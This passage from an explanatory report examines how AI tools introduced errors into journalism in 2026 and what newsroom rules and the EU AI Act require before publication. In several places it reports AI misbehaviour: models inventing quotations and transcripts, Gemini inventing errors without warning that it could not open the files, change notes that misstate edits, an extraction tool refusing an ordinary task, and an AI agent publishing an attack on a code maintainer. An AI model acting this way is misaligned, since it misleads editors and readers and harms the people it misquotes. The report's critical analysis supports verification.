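| Experiment | Links people saw | Effect of the links |
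|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Relevant or random | More trust, with a smaller rise for random links |
| Li and Aral | Valid, or broken and invented | More trust, with no difference between the two |
| Kim and colleagues | Realistic links from AI tools | More right answers accepted and fewer wrong ones |

These results are compatible if links help people who open them and mislead people who only notice them. Kim's participants had a specific question to answer correctly, and in the researchers' earlier think-aloud study, people relied less on wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information. An editor who opens the citations should therefore gain more from them than an ordinary reader does, but she can still misread the page, as some of the dermatologists did.

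Most people rarely open the references a chatbot gives. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a study of several chatbots, found that users moved the mouse over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates for any of the chatbots. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers, even those from Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

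The figure is even lower among the public. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 4% of respondents in 27 markets say they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, and only about one person in ten uses a chatbot for news in a given week, so the rate among users is probably much higher. The respondents are also readers, who have no duty to check anything. People who click through from chatbots are more likely than users of search engines or social media to do so to verify a fact (44%) or look into the source (43%).

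The Decoder reports that in a legal dispute over false claims in AI Overviews, Google argued that people can verify the source as they would with ordinary search results. The figures above suggest that few will. Google also displays an explanation that its AI search draws on "high quality web results" to reduce hallucinations. When Li and Aral showed people this explanation, it didn't change trust on average, though it raised trust among those who had never used generative AI. The explanation describes what Google wants the product to do, so readers can't use it to tell whether a particular answer is right.

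Citations are most useful to a reviewer when she can check them quickly. Linking every sentence to a 200-page report looks thorough but leaves her nearly all the work. If a citation gives the page number and the exact supporting words, she can test the claim in under a minute. Good citations make checking faster even if they don't make the answers more accurate.

### What the model changed and what it left unchecked

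When a reporter asks a model to tighten a story, she gets a clean new version and perhaps a sentence about what the model did. "Tightened for clarity" would describe all six changes to the sentence about road markings, including the removal of Dr Rees's name. A note that read "removed the name of the survey's leader; changed 'may have contributed' to 'have cut'" would let the editor restore the name and the original wording in seconds.

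The model generates its note listing the changes in the same way as the rest of its text, so the note can be wrong too. It may omit a change or include one that the model never made. Kim and colleagues make a related point that a model's explanation gives reasons why an answer is right but doesn't necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it. A document-comparison program is safer because it compares the two versions directly and marks every word that differs. But it can't tell a harmless change from a serious one, and if the model has rewritten a whole paragraph, it will mark nearly everything in it. The comparison is therefore most useful to the editor when the model changes only what it was asked to change. The students' essays showed that models often change more than that.

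It's harder to find out what a model didn't check. When Gemini invented errors for the 48 papers, it gave no warning that anything had gone wrong. An honest "I couldn't open these files" would have been far more useful, but right-or-wrong tests mark that kind of answer as a failure. Kalai and colleagues note that such tests also give no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant, both of which would save an editor time.

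A record that the assistant didn't write is better evidence of what it did than its own account. The software around the assistant can log which searches it ran and which pages it opened. If a draft cites the council's road survey but the log doesn't show that the assistant opened the survey, the editor should treat everything credited to it as unchecked.

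## How have errors from AI tools reached publication?

In four well-documented cases from 2026, writers published AI-generated quotations that the people named had never said. All four had reason to know the risk. One covered AI for a technology site, one was a bureau chief at The New York Times, one had edited a national newspaper, and one had written a book about AI and truth.

### A blog post and a speech

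On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs. Shambaugh had turned down code from an AI agent, and an attack on him had then appeared on the agent's website. The story attributed quotes to his blog post about the incident, but according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, he had not written or said them.

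Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the story's two authors, took the blame. Tobitt (2026) quotes his account in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette. Edwards wanted to add material from the post to an existing draft, so he asked an experimental tool based on Claude Code to extract verbatim passages. The tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase ended up in his notes. He then presented it as a quotation in the draft without checking the blog. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards was working from bed with a fever.

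In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh had guessed instead that ChatGPT made up the quotations because it couldn't open his site, which blocks AI programs. If Edwards is right, ChatGPT had the full text of the post, so better access to the source wouldn't have prevented the error.

What Shambaugh suspected did happen at the Danish newspaper Berlingske, though. In May the paper suspended a journalist who had used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotes from one of its earlier articles. The tool never received the article and made up the results. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs.

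Edwards could have found the error at Ars Technica in seconds by searching the post for a few words. The site already banned unlabelled AI-generated material, but that rule does little to help an editor who has no reason to suspect that a quotation came from AI. Nobody at the site had contacted Shambaugh before publication, so he found the error only after the story ran. Ars Technica withdrew the story the same day and later apologised, and Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. The site now forbids reporters to use AI to extract or summarise material they attribute to a named person, even as a paraphrase.

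The New York Times made a similar error two months later. Its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, wrote about how Prime Minister Mark Carney had secured a majority with the help of politicians who switched parties. She quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that "these turncoats" should resign that night and stand for election again the next day. He hadn't said it; according to the newspaper's note, the remark was an AI-generated summary of his views that the tool had presented as a quotation.

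Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, obtained a fuller explanation from a spokesperson. The reporter had asked an AI tool for Poilievre's most recent public remarks, and it returned a link to a video of a speech and what looked like a transcript of parts of it. She could have checked the words by playing the video, but the supposed transcript made that seem unnecessary.

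The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who changes sides. Willison (2026) reproduces a line of the note confirming that he didn't call anyone a turncoat in that speech. The false version was ruder and also misrepresented his position, because it had him calling on politicians to resign when he had proposed a new power for voters.

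The day after the article appeared, a reader named Iris asked on the social network Bluesky about the quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre, because she couldn't find it in his March speeches. The New York Times corrected it on 1 May, 17 days after publication. Its spokesperson said the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the quotation had also run in print, on page A7, before the correction.

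The note says that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. It doesn't mention her editors, although the policy that Cyca quotes requires editors to review everything the newspaper produces. Futurism reported that the newspaper soon afterwards reminded its freelancers of their much stricter AI rules, but this error came from a staff member.

### Working from summaries

Peter Vandermeersch repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. He had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and then chief executive of the Irish branch of its owner, the European group Mediahuis. In late 2025 he became the group's fellow for journalism and society and wrote a newsletter partly about the responsible use of AI. He fed reports to ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool, and wrote from their summaries.

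A freelance journalist, Menno van den Bos, read Vandermeersch's piece about an issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) and suspected that AI had introduced errors. He contacted CJR, compared quotations in the newsletter with their supposed sources, and asked the people quoted whether they had said them. In March 2026 NRC, which Vandermeersch had once edited, published van den Bos's findings. False or untraceable quotations appeared in 15 of 53 posts (28%). Euronews (2026) reported that seven people confirmed they had never made the statements. One was Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, whom Vandermeersch had quoted as saying that journalism's next frontier was "immersive understanding".

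Vandermeersch admitted putting words into people's mouths and said he should have presented them as paraphrases. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* asks whether the tools invented the direct speech or he turned their summaries into quotations himself. If he did, the summaries may have been fair and the error his own. But in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a commentator he misquoted objects that he can't have been paraphrasing her, because there was no original statement. The piece about CJR's issue contained false quotations from eight people, and van den Bos couldn't find the words anywhere else either. At least some of the errors therefore probably began with the tools.

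The Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, both Mediahuis titles, had republished some of the posts. Their editors could have checked the quotations, but they had reported to Vandermeersch only months earlier, when he was chief executive, which probably made it harder to ask him where he got them. Late in 2025, Vandermeersch noticed that two articles contained quotations made up by AI and left them uncorrected, whereas the formula for published errors assumes that reviewers fix the errors they find. After the NRC story, Mediahuis suspended him and the two newspapers took the articles down.

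### Five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a media non-profit, had far more help from editors on his book *The Future of Truth*, which came out in May 2026 and has more than 400 citations. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes five editorial rounds with over 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders questioned his citations. He used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments.

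Five days after the book was published, a New York Times reporter rang Rosenbaum about a quotation from an anonymous defence researcher. The newspaper's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections its staff had reviewed. Rosenbaum first spoke of "a handful", but by October he had counted 26 faulty quotations.

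The faulty quotations in Rosenbaum's book went wrong in different ways, which makes it more instructive than the other cases. The technology journalist Kara Swisher never said the words Rosenbaum credited to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told the newspaper that two quotations weren't in her book and contradicted her views. Meredith Broussard had said what Rosenbaum quoted, but in a radio interview, not in the book he cited. Rosenbaum also joined a real phrase from Lee McIntyre, who studies attacks on truth, to one that McIntyre didn't recognise.

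An editor who knew Barrett's research might have questioned her quotations without checking a source. Subject knowledge wouldn't have helped with McIntyre's, because even he thought the ideas fitted his work and doubted only the wording. Searching Broussard's book would have exposed the wrong citation, but an editor who found the words through a web search might have accepted it.

Rosenbaum says AI altered some quotations while he was using it to edit. If so, they may have been correct when he first wrote them down, and a careful check of his research notes would have found no error. Only a check of the final text against the sources would have been sure to catch the change. His account is plausible for a spliced quotation like McIntyre's, but much less so for words that Barrett never wrote and disagrees with. He also has an interest in blaming the tools, and his judgement of them is still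 uneven. In the same essay, he asks ChatGPT for OpenAI's position on truth and prints the reply, which isn't evidence of the company's position.

He also says that the obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, were easy to catch, while some that read cleanly survived. Five rounds of editing can easily produce this result, because each round removes only the errors that look wrong. Spot checks wouldn't have offered much protection. If the book contained 400 quotations and 26 were faulty, an editor who checked ten at random would have missed all the faulty ones about half the time.

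Rosenbaum lost several events because of the publicity. According to AI Directory, Wired retracted an excerpt because of doubts about how he had written it. He has corrected the Swisher quotation in a new edition, this time confirming it with her.

### Why nobody went back to the source

| Writer or publication | What the writer relied on | Check that was available | Who found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
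| Ars Technica | ChatGPT's paraphrase of a blog post | Search the post | The man quoted |
| The New York Times | Supposed transcript of a speech | Play the video | A reader |
| Vandermeersch | AI summaries of reports | Search the reports | A freelance journalist |
| Rosenbaum | Research and editing with AI | Open the cited works | A newspaper reporter |

People outside the organisations exposed all of these errors. They weren't necessarily more skilled than the editors, but they asked where the words came from, while the editors apparently assumed they knew.

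The errors may have been harder to catch because they were in quotations. An editor can rewrite a reporter's clumsy sentence but isn't supposed to change what somebody said, so she is unlikely to question a quotation that makes sense. These quotations were complete, tidy sentences on the right subject, attributed to people who might well have held such views.

In at least the first three cases, the writer also mistook a summary for a verbatim record. A reporter can avoid this by keeping quotations in a separate file and pasting them in only from the original, never from a model's answer. Rosenbaum's experience suggests also searching the sources for every quotation again after the last edit. A program can do most of that work when the sources are in writing.

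### The errors that become public

These cases show how errors get through, but not how often. Editors rarely announce that they caught a false quotation, so a list like this leaves out most of the successes of human review. It also leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. Even Vandermeersch's 28% reflects only one man's habits and counts only the false quotations that were found.

False quotations are probably overrepresented too, because the person misquoted can object. If a model changes "may have contributed" to "have cut", or drops the name of the person making a claim, there may be nobody to complain. These less obvious errors were common in the experiments but rarely appear among the scandals. Tobitt's list does include several mistakes that anyone reading the story before publication could have spotted. For example, the Telegraph published a story about Donald Trump's trip to China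 with a paragraph, apparently from a chatbot, offering "two additional subheads" for the piece.

The four cases also involve added errors, so they provide little evidence about bad sources. In May 2026 several British newspapers and the New York Post reported that Thai policemen disguised as women in a dance troupe had caught a drug dealer. The picture came from a police station's Facebook page, but somebody had used AI to add the costumes. An editor who compared the story with its source would have found that they matched. Calling the station would have been a better check, as it later said that the picture was AI.

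Editors can also repeat other publications' mistakes about who a writer is. Several Canadian publications ran articles by a "Daniel Robson", who appears not to exist. Les Perreaux, editor-in-chief of the magazine Policy Options, accepted a piece partly because Robson's byline had already appeared elsewhere. Perreaux calls this a "trust cascade", in which editors treat earlier publication as a credential.

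### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references should be easier to stop than false quotations, but they still reach publication. The Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer describes its research into such references in *Verantwoording bij het onderzoek naar spookbronnen in wetenschappelijke artikelen* (2026). It reports that dozens of papers accepted by NeurIPS cited publications that don't exist. NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious AI conferences, where every paper is peer-reviewed and only a fraction are accepted. Similar cases followed at other conferences and in journals, and prompted the magazine to investigate Dutch universities with Utrecht University's Data School.

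Dozens of papers are a small share of the thousands the conference accepts, and a paper with one false reference may still report a sound experiment. But the specialist reviewers missed an error that takes no expertise to find, probably because they were judging the method and results and treated the reference list as background. Readers of the heart study probably missed its impossible numbers for a similar reason.

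Specialists needn't spend their time checking that cited papers exist. Before a paper reaches them, a program can search a database for every title in the reference list and pass the ones it can't find to a person. Some of those will be real, since databases have gaps and authors misspell titles. The program also can't check whether a real paper supports the claim it's cited for, so reviewers would still have to do that.

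### Fifty stories a day

Rosenbaum's editors had 15 months, but some newsrooms now use AI to publish so quickly that each article gets only minutes. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that Quartz, a business news site, published at least 52 articles under one byline on 8 October 2026, and puts the writer's output at about 20,000 words a day. In an eight-hour day, 52 articles leave just over nine minutes each for finding the story, running the tool, checking the result and publishing it. Reading 20,000 words once, at 250 words a minute, takes 80 minutes.

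Waugh counted only articles, so the count isn't evidence that Quartz's stories are wrong. The working day may be longer, and other people may help. But the articles are mostly rewrites of other publications' work, so they can repeat errors from the originals as well as add new ones. Quartz also had this problem under a previous owner. Harrison Dupré reported in *Quartz Is Publishing AI-Generated Articles Based on Other AI Slop* that it published AI-generated articles with a warning that they might contain mistakes, and that some of them drew on other AI-generated pages.

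Higher output leads to more published errors because there are more drafts and less time to check each one. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in five contains an added error. An editor who handles five drafts a day and compares them with their sources might catch 75% of the errors, and would publish about one error every four days. If she handled 52 drafts a day and could only read them through, she might catch 29%, the share that peer reviewers found in the first *BMJ* paper. She would then publish about seven errors a day, roughly thirty times as many as before, from about ten times as many drafts.

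Newsquest, a British publisher of local newspapers, has a more modest system. It had seven "AI-assisted reporters" at the end of 2023 and 36 by the time Maher described their work in *Newsquest now employing 36 ‘AI-assisted reporters’*. They put press releases through a tool that turns them into stories, then check the facts and quotations. This is a sensible way to catch errors the tool adds, but it offers little protection against problems in the press release itself, where the studies of health news found most of the exaggeration.

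Errors in AI-assisted work are often small. The Sacramento Bee produces articles with CSA, a tool from its owner, McClatchy. CJR reports that some evening roundups mixed up the days of the week, a mistake readers can correct for themselves. In another article, an editor thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement, and only someone with the reporter's notes could resolve that.

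A byline doesn't always show that somebody checked the story. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter at The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, found that the newspaper's website had published a story under her name while she was on her honeymoon. She had neither written nor read it. The website removed her name and credited the story to a desk that uses AI tools and says its staff review the results.

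### Testing before publication

A newsroom can find a tool's errors before readers do. The Norwegian newsrooms that wanted election chatbots in 2025 dropped the idea after finding that the answers weren't accurate enough.

Other organisations have published the output of their tests. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken printed a fact box about an author that got his prizes and books wrong. Its correction said the errors arose while staff were testing new AI tools. The editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, said somebody had used an open AI tool instead of the newspaper's own, which draws on its archive, and nobody had checked the result. The newspaper's rules required a check, so the testing also exposed a weakness in its review process.

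The Belgian publisher of Elle and Marie Claire also described its AI-written articles as a test, after the broadcaster VRT found them under the names of invented journalists. An executive said that no editor had reviewed them. The publisher then added a notice saying that the editorial team had reviewed and edited them. Perhaps the editors did so in between, but readers had already been exposed to any errors without knowing that the articles were a test.

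A newsroom could run a simple private test by first deciding how many errors it would tolerate, then running the tool on fifty old stories and having people compare every claim with the sources. Fifty clean results would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a tool that made errors in 6% of its stories would still have about a 5% chance of making none in fifty ($0.94^{50}$). At 52 stories a day, that error rate would produce about three faulty drafts.

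## What do newsrooms and the law require before publication?

Politiken required somebody to check what an AI tool produced, but nobody did. Many large news organisations have a similar rule. They disagree about which uses of AI to allow, but they require a journalist to review or approve the material before publication. Few of their rules describe what the check should involve.

### Which uses the rules allow, and who has to check

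The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has let its staff do more with AI over time. Its first rules, which Barrett set out in *Standards around generative AI* (2023), required staff to treat a model's output as unvetted source material and made AP journalists accountable for the accuracy and fairness of what they share. In a later update, AP announced experiments with Spanish translations, news summaries and headlines, in which an AP journalist first writes the story and a staff member edits what the model produces from it. AP revised the rules again in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), journalists may use AI for early-stage research, transcription, document summaries, translation, grammar and headlines. A journalist must review all the output, and AI can't replace original reporting or fact-checking.

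Telling journalists to treat AI output as "unvetted source material" is more useful than requiring that it be "reviewed by a journalist". A reporter who gets an anonymous tip asks where it came from and whether it's true, however well it's written. If she does the same with a model's answer, she may find errors the model took from its sources as well as errors it added. A rule that only requires review lets her choose which checks to make, and she can satisfy it by reading the draft once.

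AP's early experiments were also easier to check than the uses it allows now. An editor checking a Spanish translation can compare it with the English story, which an AP journalist has already vetted. Early-stage research, which AP now allows, can bring in pages that nobody at AP has read.

Tani (2026), in *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP*, reported that a senior product manager at AP had told colleagues that resistance to AI was "futile" and had suggested that reporters could collect quotes at an event and have a model write the story. AP replied that the discussion didn't reflect its overall position. To check a story made that way, an editor would need the reporter's notes or recording, because no published original would exist.

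Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, compared three other organisations. The news agency Reuters uses AI to speed up financial reporting, and its journalists verify AI-generated content before publication. The BBC keeps to low-risk tasks such as summaries and translation, with compulsory human review and clear labels. The Guardian uses AI for support work, such as transcription and photo descriptions for screen readers. The comparison draws on public documents up to 2025, so it covers what the three organisations promised but not how carefully their staff check AI output.

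Under the Financial Times's code of conduct, quoted by Tobitt, the "default position" is that generative AI must not write article text or create anything else for readers. Exceptions need approval and must meet certain conditions. The Wall Street Journal's published statement on AI is looser. It lists data investigations, summaries and translation among its uses of AI, and a journalist reviews work that includes AI inputs before publication.

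| Organisation | What AI may do | What has to happen before publication |
|---|---|---|
| AP | Early research, transcription, translation, summaries, headlines, grammar | A journalist reviews the output |
| Reuters | Speed up financial reporting | Journalists verify the content |
| BBC | Low-risk tasks such as summaries and translation | A person reviews it, and the BBC labels it |
| The New York Times, staff | Tasks suited to approved tools | Editors review everything the newspaper produces |
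| The New York Times, freelancers | "High-level" brainstorming | The freelancer submits only original human work |
| Financial Times | No article text, by default | Any exception needs approval |
| The Wall Street Journal, newsroom | Data investigations, summaries, translation, audio versions | A journalist reviews the work |

None of the phrases in the last column tells the journalist what to compare the text with.

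Ars Technica is an exception because its policy specifies the check. It forbids publishing claims that rest solely on AI summaries, and reporters can't describe material as "reviewed" unless they have examined it directly. Anything attributed to a named source must come from the reporter's own work with interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents. An editor can enforce this by asking the reporter to show the original passage, which would have caught the site's own false quotations.

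*Guiding the way* (De-Lima-Santos and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 sets of AI guidelines from 17 countries and found that human oversight was among their shared principles. European and North American organisations wrote most of the guidelines, so this doesn't show that newsrooms worldwide agree. CNTI's research review, *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), notes that policies lag behind the technology and that research lags behind the policies.

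Some rules allow publication without prior review. Poynter's *Our use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2025), a template that American newsrooms can adapt, makes journalists responsible for everything they publish. But it lets a newsroom's chatbot answer readers without anyone reviewing the answers first, provided that the newsroom builds in safeguards, uses verified material and monitors the results. This exception is sensible, since nobody can approve thousands of answers one by one. But without an editor checking each answer, the reliability of the answers depends heavily on the quality of the articles the chatbot draws on.

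### Who answers for a mistake

Newsroom rules mostly put responsibility on the journalist. In a guide to writing AI policies in Columbia Journalism Review, Laura Zelenko, head of editorial standards at Bloomberg News, says that nothing gets published without human oversight and that every journalist is responsible for every word they publish. IPSO, which handles complaints about much of the British press, says in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that responsibility for published content always rests with the publisher. These positions are compatible because a reader can complain to IPSO about a newspaper, while the newspaper decides what to do about the reporter.

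Professional codes have less force. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, is rewriting its code of ethics for the first time since 2014, partly because of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Journalism’s ethics code gets an AI-era rewrite as trust in media craters* (2026). Nobody can enforce the draft, so a newsroom that wants reporters to open their sources will have to require it in its own rules.

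### Banning the tool

A publisher can also try to prevent AI-added errors by keeping models away from the text, as The New York Times does with freelancers. In May 2026, it sent them a reminder pointing to a document that, as Futurism reported, bars them from using generative AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. They also can't submit anything they have put into such a tool, so a freelancer who pastes a finished article into ChatGPT only to check for typos can't submit it, even if she ignores the answer. The document also names AI-powered search, including Google's AI Overviews.

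The New York Times had reasons to be strict. A contributor to its Modern Love column had used chatbots to plan and edit a personal essay, and in April the newspaper dropped a freelancer whose AI-assisted book review contained plagiarism. Its staff, however, follow separate guidelines and work with approved tools.

The difference makes some sense because the newspaper can train its employees, choose their tools and look at their notes, while a freelancer may send in one article and never write for it again. But the editor can't see how the freelancer wrote that article. If a freelancer breaks the ban and hides it, the editor may assume a person wrote the text and check less carefully for the errors that models tend to add. A ban therefore works best when the editor checks for those errors anyway.

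Future, a British magazine publisher, bars its editorial teams from using AI to write new articles but lets them use it to correct spelling or condense a finished article that a person wrote. This allows the kind of edit that changed "may have contributed" to "have cut" in the imaginary story about road markings.

### Two columns in August

On Thursday 13 August 2026 the Financial Times published a column about Donald Trump's tariffs by Ricardo Hausmann, an economist at Harvard. Readers complained in the comments that it sounded like AI. By Sunday, according to Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article*, the newspaper had added a note at the top. The note said that AI "was used to condense a longer draft" before Hausmann submitted the column, and that the newspaper's code specifically prohibits AI in the writing process.

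On Monday 24 August The Wall Street Journal published an article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking the US Treasury's intervention in the bond market. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, is a former colleague of his. Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text came from AI, rated the article 100% AI-generated. The next day Druckenmiller told NOTUS, a Washington news site, "of course I used AI". He denied that AI had written the whole article and said he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions (NOTUS, *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*).

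The Wall Street Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended Druckenmiller. He said the newspaper asks whether a contributor's article reflects an original argument and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. He also said nobody could doubt that this was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". The newspaper added no note, according to a news report carried by Jewish World Review. Gigot speaks only for the opinion pages, and the newsroom has different rules. LoGiurato (2026), in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*, reported that some newsroom staff and their union were worried about the precedent.

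The case for the Financial Times is that its editors couldn't check what the model had removed. They began work on a text that it had already shortened, and they didn't know that a longer draft existed. If the model had dropped a qualification, they couldn't have seen that from the text. Hausmann could have compared the two versions, but the newspaper couldn't tell whether he had done so carefully. A rule about how people write also spares editors from deciding which contributors are careful enough to use a model, and it applies equally to a Harvard professor and a first-time freelancer. The newspaper's *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) covers contributors as well as employees.

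Chris Roberts, a journalism professor who is helping to rewrite the Society of Professional Journalists' code, told NOTUS that AI raises questions about how much time and thought went into a piece. Tornoe goes further in *AI-generated cartoons and columns expose why newsrooms need stronger standards and transparency*, arguing that editors who let chatbots do the writing also outsource the thinking they wanted from the writer. A columnist who writes out each step of an argument may find that one doesn't work, but she may miss the flaw if a model writes that step smoothly for her.

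There is also a good case for Gigot's position. Readers of Druckenmiller's article wanted to know what a famous investor thought about the bond market, and he had read the text and put his name to it. "It's my message," he told NOTUS. Politicians and chief executives have long signed articles that somebody else drafted. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes Gigot's column on the affair, where Gigot asks how different a speechwriter is from AI that streamlines an essay. His own staff can't let AI draft a column or an editorial, because their readers are paying for their ideas and prose. He argues that outside contributors aren't professional writers and matter for what they know.

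He also doubts that a duty to disclose would work. According to To Vima's summary of his column, he asks whether editors would have to question every contributor about exactly how they used a chatbot, and he suggests that Druckenmiller's real offence was admitting it. He has a point about incentives, because a newspaper that punishes only contributors who admit using a chatbot will soon get fewer admissions and know less about how contributors wrote the articles it has to check.

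Two differences weaken the comparison between AI models and speechwriters. An editor who doubts a figure can ask the speechwriter where it came from, and a good speechwriter will have kept the document, whereas a model asked the same question may cite a source that doesn't exist. Speechwriters can also lose their jobs over a false figure, so they have a reason to get it right before the editor asks.

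Gigot's test is a reasonable way to decide whose opinions deserve space, but it doesn't establish whether what they write is accurate. Peter Vandermeersch would have passed it easily, despite the false quotations in his newsletters. Editors can even miss more errors if they take an author's standing as a reason to check less.

Enforcing the Financial Times' rule doesn't show whether an article's facts are correct either. The newspaper didn't say in its published note whether anyone had compared the column with Hausmann's longer draft, which was the obvious thing to do once it knew about the draft. The note also simplifies the code by describing a default position with exceptions as a specific prohibition.

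Hausmann's column states that America's current account deficit in 2025 was $1.18 trillion, virtually the same as the year before. An editor can check that against the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's tables in a few minutes, whether Hausmann or a model wrote the sentence. She then has to decide whether "virtually" is fair. It is harder to find out whether the longer draft contained a reservation that the column lacks, because she needs the draft to do so. A newspaper that accepts Gigot's view of authorship could still ask contributors who use AI to send the version they wrote before the model changed it. If a model drafted the article from scratch, there would be no such version, but an editor could ask for the notes behind the article.

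Both newspapers left the articles online, unlike two Australian publications in earlier cases. Tobitt reports that the website Crikey took down a series because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, and that The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. Removing an article upholds the newspaper's rule but deprives readers of work that may be accurate. If the only known fault is the method, the newspaper would learn much more about whether to keep the article by checking it against the sources.

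Detection software can't settle such cases either. Pangram marked Hausmann's column as 79% AI, but according to the newspaper's note, he says he wrote a longer draft first. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* found Pangram very accurate in informal tests, though some people complain of false positives. Even a perfect detector would show only who chose the words, so it would not catch a false statement written by a person.

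### Europe's label, and how review removes it

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on this subject. Article 50(4) covers text published by a "deployer", a person or organisation that uses an AI system for something other than private purposes. A deployer that publishes text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it.

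The duty to label the text has two exceptions. One covers uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The other, which matters to newspapers, applies when the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Amendments in 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026. An article in World Commerce Review notes that the transparency rules are now in effect. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two.

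If the imaginary newspaper were in Ireland and published the model's draft about Cwmbran's roundabouts without anyone reading it first, it would probably have to label the draft, assuming that roundabouts count as a matter of public interest. If the editor spent twenty minutes on the draft and the newspaper accepted responsibility for it, no label would be needed, even if she opened none of the sources and left the invented plaque in. The Act doesn't define human review, set a minimum time for it or require a comparison with the sources, though a court might decide that a quick glance isn't enough.

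An early draft of the European Commission's code of practice on labelling, from December 2025, asked publishers that rely on the exception to document the review and identify the person responsible. Such a record makes it harder to claim a review that never took place, but it can't show that the reviewer checked the right things.

The exception is still a reasonable compromise. Without it, a newspaper that used a model to restructure a carefully checked report would have to label it the same way as a website that published a model's first answer, and readers couldn't tell the two apart. The law also doesn't make officials judge how well newspapers edit, scrutiny that many journalists would dislike more than a label. The drawback is that the exception relies on editorial review, and nobody has measured what share of errors that review catches. The exception covers only text, so publishers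 must still label deepfakes, such as a realistic fake picture of a real person, even if an editor has approved them.

The two August columns would probably qualify for the exemption from disclosure if the Act applied to them. Editors handled each column before publication, and each newspaper is responsible for what it prints. The Financial Times' note went beyond what Article 50(4) would have required, and The Wall Street Journal's lack of a note would have been lawful.

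### Bills and union contracts in the United States

New York's proposed NY FAIR News Act, as introduced in February 2026, would require news organisations to label content substantially created by generative AI and have an employee with editorial control approve it before publication. Under the European rule, by contrast, review can replace the label. An American law like the New York bill would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to tell newspapers what to print.

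In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico, a political news company, had broken its contract with its journalists' union. The contract required the company to give notice before introducing AI tools that would affect the journalists' work, and to have human oversight when it used AI in newsgathering. The dispute was about automatic summaries of live political events in 2024 and a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. The ruling applies to one company's contract, so it doesn't bind other newsrooms, but it shows that people outside management can enforce human oversight when a contract gives them the right to. The journalists could bring a case without proving that a particular error had harmed a reader.

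### Does approval only move the blame?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a general objection to rules of this kind. Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and let the agencies and companies behind it pass responsibility to the person who approves its output.

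The argument carries over easily to an editor who has 52 drafts and one working day, even though a reader can switch newspapers but can't escape a government decision, such as who gets a benefit. The editor's employer can truthfully say that a journalist reviewed every article. If an article libels somebody, the review makes her look careless, although the company chose the tool and set the pace.

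A publisher's stated rule can be a poor guide to its practice. Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, told Futurism that human editors are now responsible for reviewing and approving its articles, which is close to what Reuters or the BBC would say. According to Tobitt's account of the investigation, the sites still appear to publish articles written entirely by AI, including personal essays under the byline of an "editorial team". Some named writers are credited with more stories in a week than one person could plausibly produce. In April, before the company changed its policy, one site published an article that opened with a model's statement that it had all the verified sources it needed and would now write the piece.

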